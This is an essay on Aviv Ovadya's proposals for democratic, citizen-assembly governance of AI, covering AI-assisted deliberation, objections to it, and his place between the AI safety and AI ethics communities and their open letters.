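The political theorist Hélène Landemore, a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, would prefer an in-person process in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly. But in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), she argues that the world may not have the few years this needs. She would therefore start with a consultation through the major chatbots, which could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. Online deliberations between people would then revise the draft, and national and global assemblies could later amend or replace it.

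The result would have about as much legal force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. Landemore expects countries and companies that refuse to take part to face other penalties, such as losing access to joint safety research or favorable supplies of chips. Those penalties would be real only if the countries and companies that control the research and chips agreed to impose them.

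### Would democratic states fall behind?

Ovadya and colleagues also respond to the objection that democratic processes would slow AI development in democracies and let their rivals overtake them. They reply that well-funded processes need not be slow, and that good regulation may speed up innovation. They also argue that people who want democracies to lead in AI presumably want to protect democratic values, and that governing AI democratically puts those values into practice.

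This last argument gives a democracy a reason to consult its citizens, but it doesn't make holding back alone any safer. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that holds back alone gets nothing, however it reached the decision. Citizens of one country could also study the same payoffs as their government and vote to race, which is a good reason to want a global assembly as well as national ones.

That requires authoritarian states to take part. Ovadya accepts that this is a problem but sees some hope in China. Parts of the country have run representative deliberations, and Chinese citizens took part in the pilot of a global climate assembly. He suggests China might be open to such processes because they don't directly threaten its leaders, so long as it controls how they are broadcast at home.

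This shows that China may let its citizens talk, but not that it would accept limits on a strategic technology because of what they said. The condition about broadcasting is also a large concession, because Ovadya thinks assemblies gain legitimacy when the wider public can watch people like themselves learn and change their minds, and censorship could prevent that. A global assembly with Chinese members might still improve understanding between countries, but a binding agreement would need inspection and enforcement like any other arms-control treaty.

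### Do the participants know enough?

Ovadya and colleagues, like the AI & Democracy Foundation, say that assemblies should decide questions of value and leave technical ones to experts. They add that some choices that look technical, such as which data to collect, can depend heavily on values. As evidence that ordinary people can cope with technical subjects, the foundation points to Sciencewise, a publicly funded British body that runs public deliberations on science and technology.

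This is persuasive when experts broadly agree on the facts and can teach them. It is less persuasive about AI risk, where experts disagree about how dangerous advanced systems will be and how soon. The paper's questions for choosing a democracy level list a lack of expert consensus as a possible reason for either more democracy or less, and both can be right. When nobody knows the odds, how much risk to accept is largely a question of values, which favors an assembly. But its members will also find it harder to tell which experts to believe, and whoever selects the speakers will have more influence over the result.

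### Using AI to govern AI

AI could make deliberation faster and cheaper. Ovadya wants to use it to translate, summarize evidence, do some of the facilitators' work, and find statements that people with different views might all support. He says it makes sense to be cautious about using AI to govern AI, but that governance may need AI to keep up.

Ovadya and colleagues use the Habermas Machine, a research system, as an example of how much of the work AI could take on. Participants write their opinions. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement. Participants can criticize that statement, and the system then produces a revised version.

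In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) object to giving language models this kind of role. They reviewed projects that use the models to summarize opinions, combine them, represent individuals or facilitate discussion, and concluded that the models should stay "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They argue this partly because some elements of democracy are valuable in themselves, not just for their results, and because people who disagree deeply and hold unequal power need fair and transparent procedures. They would rather use AI to strengthen public debate outside those procedures.

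Accuracy doesn't fully answer them. In one experiment they discuss, 84 percent of participants said the statement an AI-assisted process assigned them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is impressive, but a person can recognize their opinion in a statement without taking any part in the compromise that follows.

Landemore accepts more use of AI but is open about its risks. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, such as stronger secularism or individualism. If such models summarized the world's opinions unchecked, those values could shape the result. It would also be hard to see how the models had turned what people said into a draft. She would have several models debate one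 another to leave a record of their disagreements, but acknowledges that a small number of labs would still control them.

The process would then depend on the labs for its tools as well as its experts. Translation carries the least risk, because bilingual participants and outside observers can check it. Drafting and combining opinions are riskier, since a slight bias could change the decision without anyone noticing. Ovadya's faster assemblies would be safest if AI helped participants understand one another and the participants themselves wrote the proposals and voted on them, though this would lose some of the speed that made AI attractive.

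## Does he belong to the AI safety camp or the AI ethics camp?

Ovadya has ties to both communities and doesn't appear to have said publicly that he belongs to either, so any placement is an inference. The evidence suggests that he is closer to AI safety in his motives, because he fears catastrophe, and to AI ethics in his remedies, because he wants to change who holds power.

### What the camps disagree about

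AI safety researchers worry mainly that people will build AI systems too capable to control, which could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. AI ethics researchers work mainly on harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing, and on the inequality and corporate power behind it. Both descriptions are simplified. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls them stereotypes and argues that many people fit neither.

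They also collect what each side says about the other. Critics from AI ethics say that safety researchers assign probabilities to disasters without evidence and divert attention and money from people whom AI is harming now. They also object that a fairly uniform group, mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, claims to speak for all of humanity. Safety researchers answer that these critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without a sound argument and often resort to insults, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect". They add that if the danger is real, working only on today's harms could be pointless.

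Much of the divide between the two camps comes from a disagreement about probability. Bristow and colleagues write that people in safety generally think someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while people in ethics consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future. Anyone who holds the second view will see money spent on the problem as wasted, and may start to doubt the motives of those who spend it.

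The camps also have different values. The safety camp mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics camp gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. They would therefore still disagree even if they agreed on the odds of a catastrophe. But both camps think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same regulations.

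### How the pause letter sharpened the dispute

The argument became much more public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them.

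The letter's first reference was to a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, one of the best-known texts in AI ethics. But Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reported that Bender called the letter a "hot mess", partly because predictions of doom help AI companies by making them seem much more powerful than they are. Other critics said the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and disregarded harm the industry was already causing.

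The signatories didn't all come from one camp, though. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy of the early signatures, includes Danielle Allen, then director of Harvard's center for ethics, and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Such lists may be unreliable, because the organizers at first named several people who had not signed. That October, the institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a second letter, which asked for US policies to address both current and future harms.

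### Where the dispute stands now

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the most systematic recent account of the two camps, compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers collected up to July 2025. Ethics researchers had long worked on injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers had mostly tried to anticipate risks from new capabilities. But the two literatures overlapped substantially on transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

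They distinguish four ways of handling the tension:

- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** researchers avoid the disagreement, often by saying that they only do technical work.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence:** both sides attend the same conferences but talk past each other.
- **Critical bridging:** they state their disagreements openly and work together on the problems they share.

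Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor the last and think it should start with shared problems rather than with trying to merge the communities or their philosophies. Their data can show that such problems exist, but they didn't try to measure whether the people involved trust one another any more than they did in 2023. Their sample also leaves out a good deal of relevant work, because the ethics papers all come from two conferences and the safety sample excludes blog posts, where much of that field's discussion takes place.

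The safety camp has split over whether anyone should build superintelligence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, contrasts people who want their own company or country to build it first, safely, with people who don't want anyone to race. Both groups had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which made preventing extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

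The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence separated the two groups. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, its backers included people well outside AI research, such as Prince Harry and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice.

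### Ovadya's ties to each camp

Ovadya's affiliations suggest ties to both camps. He has been affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization with roots in Oxford's existential-risk community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count GovAI's papers as safety research. When the *Journal of Democracy* published his essay, Ovadya also belonged to a research network at the Harvard ethics center that Allen had directed. His Bluesky profile lists both the Berkman Klein Center and GovAI.

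His projects are better evidence of what he believes than his affiliations are. Many of them, including his work on misinformation and social media platforms, would fit well in AI ethics. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he contributed in 2025 to a guide to designing better recommendation algorithms, as did Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype. In *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, he called the power of large technology companies "deeply problematic", and his main proposal is to give ordinary people some of that power.

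But his own explanation of his misinformation work sounds more like AI safety. He posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many safety researchers. In one comment, collected in *All of aviv's Comments + Replies*, Ovadya wrote that he took up the subject because he saw broken information systems as a "threat multiplier" for catastrophic risk. His reasoning seems to be that a society that can't agree on facts will handle a pandemic or a dangerous technology badly. He also proposed adapting for the forum a talk he had given at two Cambridge research centers, one of them devoted to existential risk. In its title, he claimed that a decline in people's ability to understand the world makes catastrophic risks "inevitable".

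His clearest statement about his own allegiance is a reply to a forum member who had mentioned his work. He said he hadn't been very active in the community and didn't find identities, "EA or otherwise", particularly useful. But he said he fitted all the definitions of effective altruism given by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, and used its standard test for choosing problems, based on how important, tractable and neglected each one is.

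Elsewhere he criticized the culture of effective altruism. In a discussion of art and social change, he wrote that the movement had gaps because of its "seemingly technocratic focus". In another comment he suggested building a broader identity around wisdom and doing good, since the movement's culture could push away people who shared its ideals. He thought even its name could sound intellectual and elitist. These criticisms are friendly, and he accepts much of the movement's method. They overlap with ethics researchers' criticisms of AI safety, but those researchers often attack the ideas themselves, while he complained about style and reach.

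Comparing him with the two stereotypes gives a mixed result. The first two columns follow Bristow and colleagues, and the third is an inference from his writing:

| | Ethics stereotype | Safety stereotype | Ovadya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Bias, inequality, mistreatment of workers | Human extinction | Irreversible harm and concentrated power |
| Root of the problem | Social | Technical | Mostly social: incentives and weak institutions |
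| Excitement about recent AI | Unjustified hype | Justified | Largely justified: AI is advancing faster than democracy can adapt |
| Developers' freedom to act differently | High | Limited by competition and geopolitics | Limited, unless new institutions change the incentives |
| Effective altruism | Rejects it | Draws on it | Uses its methods, dislikes its technocratic side |

His position also depends less than most positions on AI risk on whether AI will escape human control. He takes that possibility seriously, but the harm people could do with AI they control would be enough to justify his concern.

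Ovadya addresses both camps in the last sentence of *Reimagining Democracy for AI*. He writes that there is much to do right now about "present and significant risks and harms", but little time to prepare for "the even more significant crises that are coming". The words "even more" rank future dangers above present ones, which safety researchers would welcome and some ethics researchers would object to.

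Two of Ovadya's co-authors on the Democracy Levels paper have written about the divide between the camps. Luke Thorburn co-wrote the paper that calls it a "false binary", and Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote the 2026 study. Ovadya wrote neither, so these papers don't show that he considers the divide a mistake. People in either camp could support what he and his colleagues propose without changing their minds about the other camp.

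### Did he sign the open letters?

There is no record that Ovadya signed the pause letter. His name isn't in the *List of Signatories in the Letter*, but that list has only roughly 1,340 names, about 4 percent of the total, although most of the best-known signatories came first. Some of his collaborators and allies are on the list, including Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the paper on the meanings of "democratizing AI", and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in its experiment with public input.

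The letter said that decisions about replacing human workers or risking loss of control "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is close to Ovadya's own view. But it called for labs and independent experts to write the safety rules and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, and it gave the public no direct part in either.

Ovadya came closest to commenting on the letter in an interview with McCarty Carino, published the week the letter made the news. He said there were many calls to slow down the development of systems like GPT-4, "but the economic incentives aren't there", and concluded that society should become more resilient as quickly as possible. He didn't mention the letter and may have been thinking of earlier calls, but the remark suggests that he doubted a voluntary pause would work, whether or not he thought it desirable. The Decoder later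 judged that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace, so he was right about the incentives.

His name is also missing from a long list of signatories to the 2023 statement on extinction, although the list may be incomplete. Kasirzadeh and Michiel Bakker, who co-wrote the Democracy Levels paper with him, did sign, as did Jess Whittlestone, who wrote the 2019 papers on synthetic media with Ovadya. He doesn't appear to have signed or commented on the 2025 statement on superintelligence either. An absent signature is weak evidence of disagreement, since people decline to sign letters for many reasons.

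### Where each camp would resist him

Many safety researchers would hesitate to let an assembly set the level of risk a lab may take. They would rather rely on technical experts or on states, which can inspect and punish. Those who want to reach superintelligence first would also fear losing time to a binding public process. Those who want a ban worry instead that a well-run assembly might vote to go ahead. The 2025 statement guards against this by requiring scientific consensus as well as public support. Ovadya could help with the second condition, because the statement doesn't explain how to establish that the public has given informed support.

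In a forum exchange about recommendation algorithms, the safety researcher Rohin Shah raised more practical doubts. Ovadya had suggested that deliberations could identify the values such algorithms should serve. Shah replied that this might help, but that he had no strong reason to think it would. Holding a deliberation about every recommendation would be impractical, so the software would have to predict what people would conclude after careful thought, and Shah wasn't sure how easy that would be. He also questioned Ovadya's idea of favoring content that bridges political divides, because news and politics nearly always divide people, and an algorithm might stop recommending them and leave the public ignorant.

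Objections from the AI ethics camp would start with Farrell's suspicion that companies use these exercises to gain legitimacy, and Ovadya has advised several of those companies. The AI & Democracy Foundation knows this criticism. Its *How does this relate to similar efforts?* (2026) cites a paper in which Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn that powerful institutions can co-opt participatory AI. It also cites technical work on aligning AI with diverse values, and describes the foundation's own focus as designing institutions.

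Ethics scholars who want to give priority to the people AI harms most could also object to the lottery itself, because it selects a representative sample. In an assembly of a hundred, a group that makes up 2 percent of the population gets about two seats, even if a biased hiring system does most of its damage to that group. Ovadya answers that the assembly also hears from affected groups and acts as a "democratic adjudicator" between them. The group could then testify, but the other ninety-eight members would still decide how much its testimony counts.
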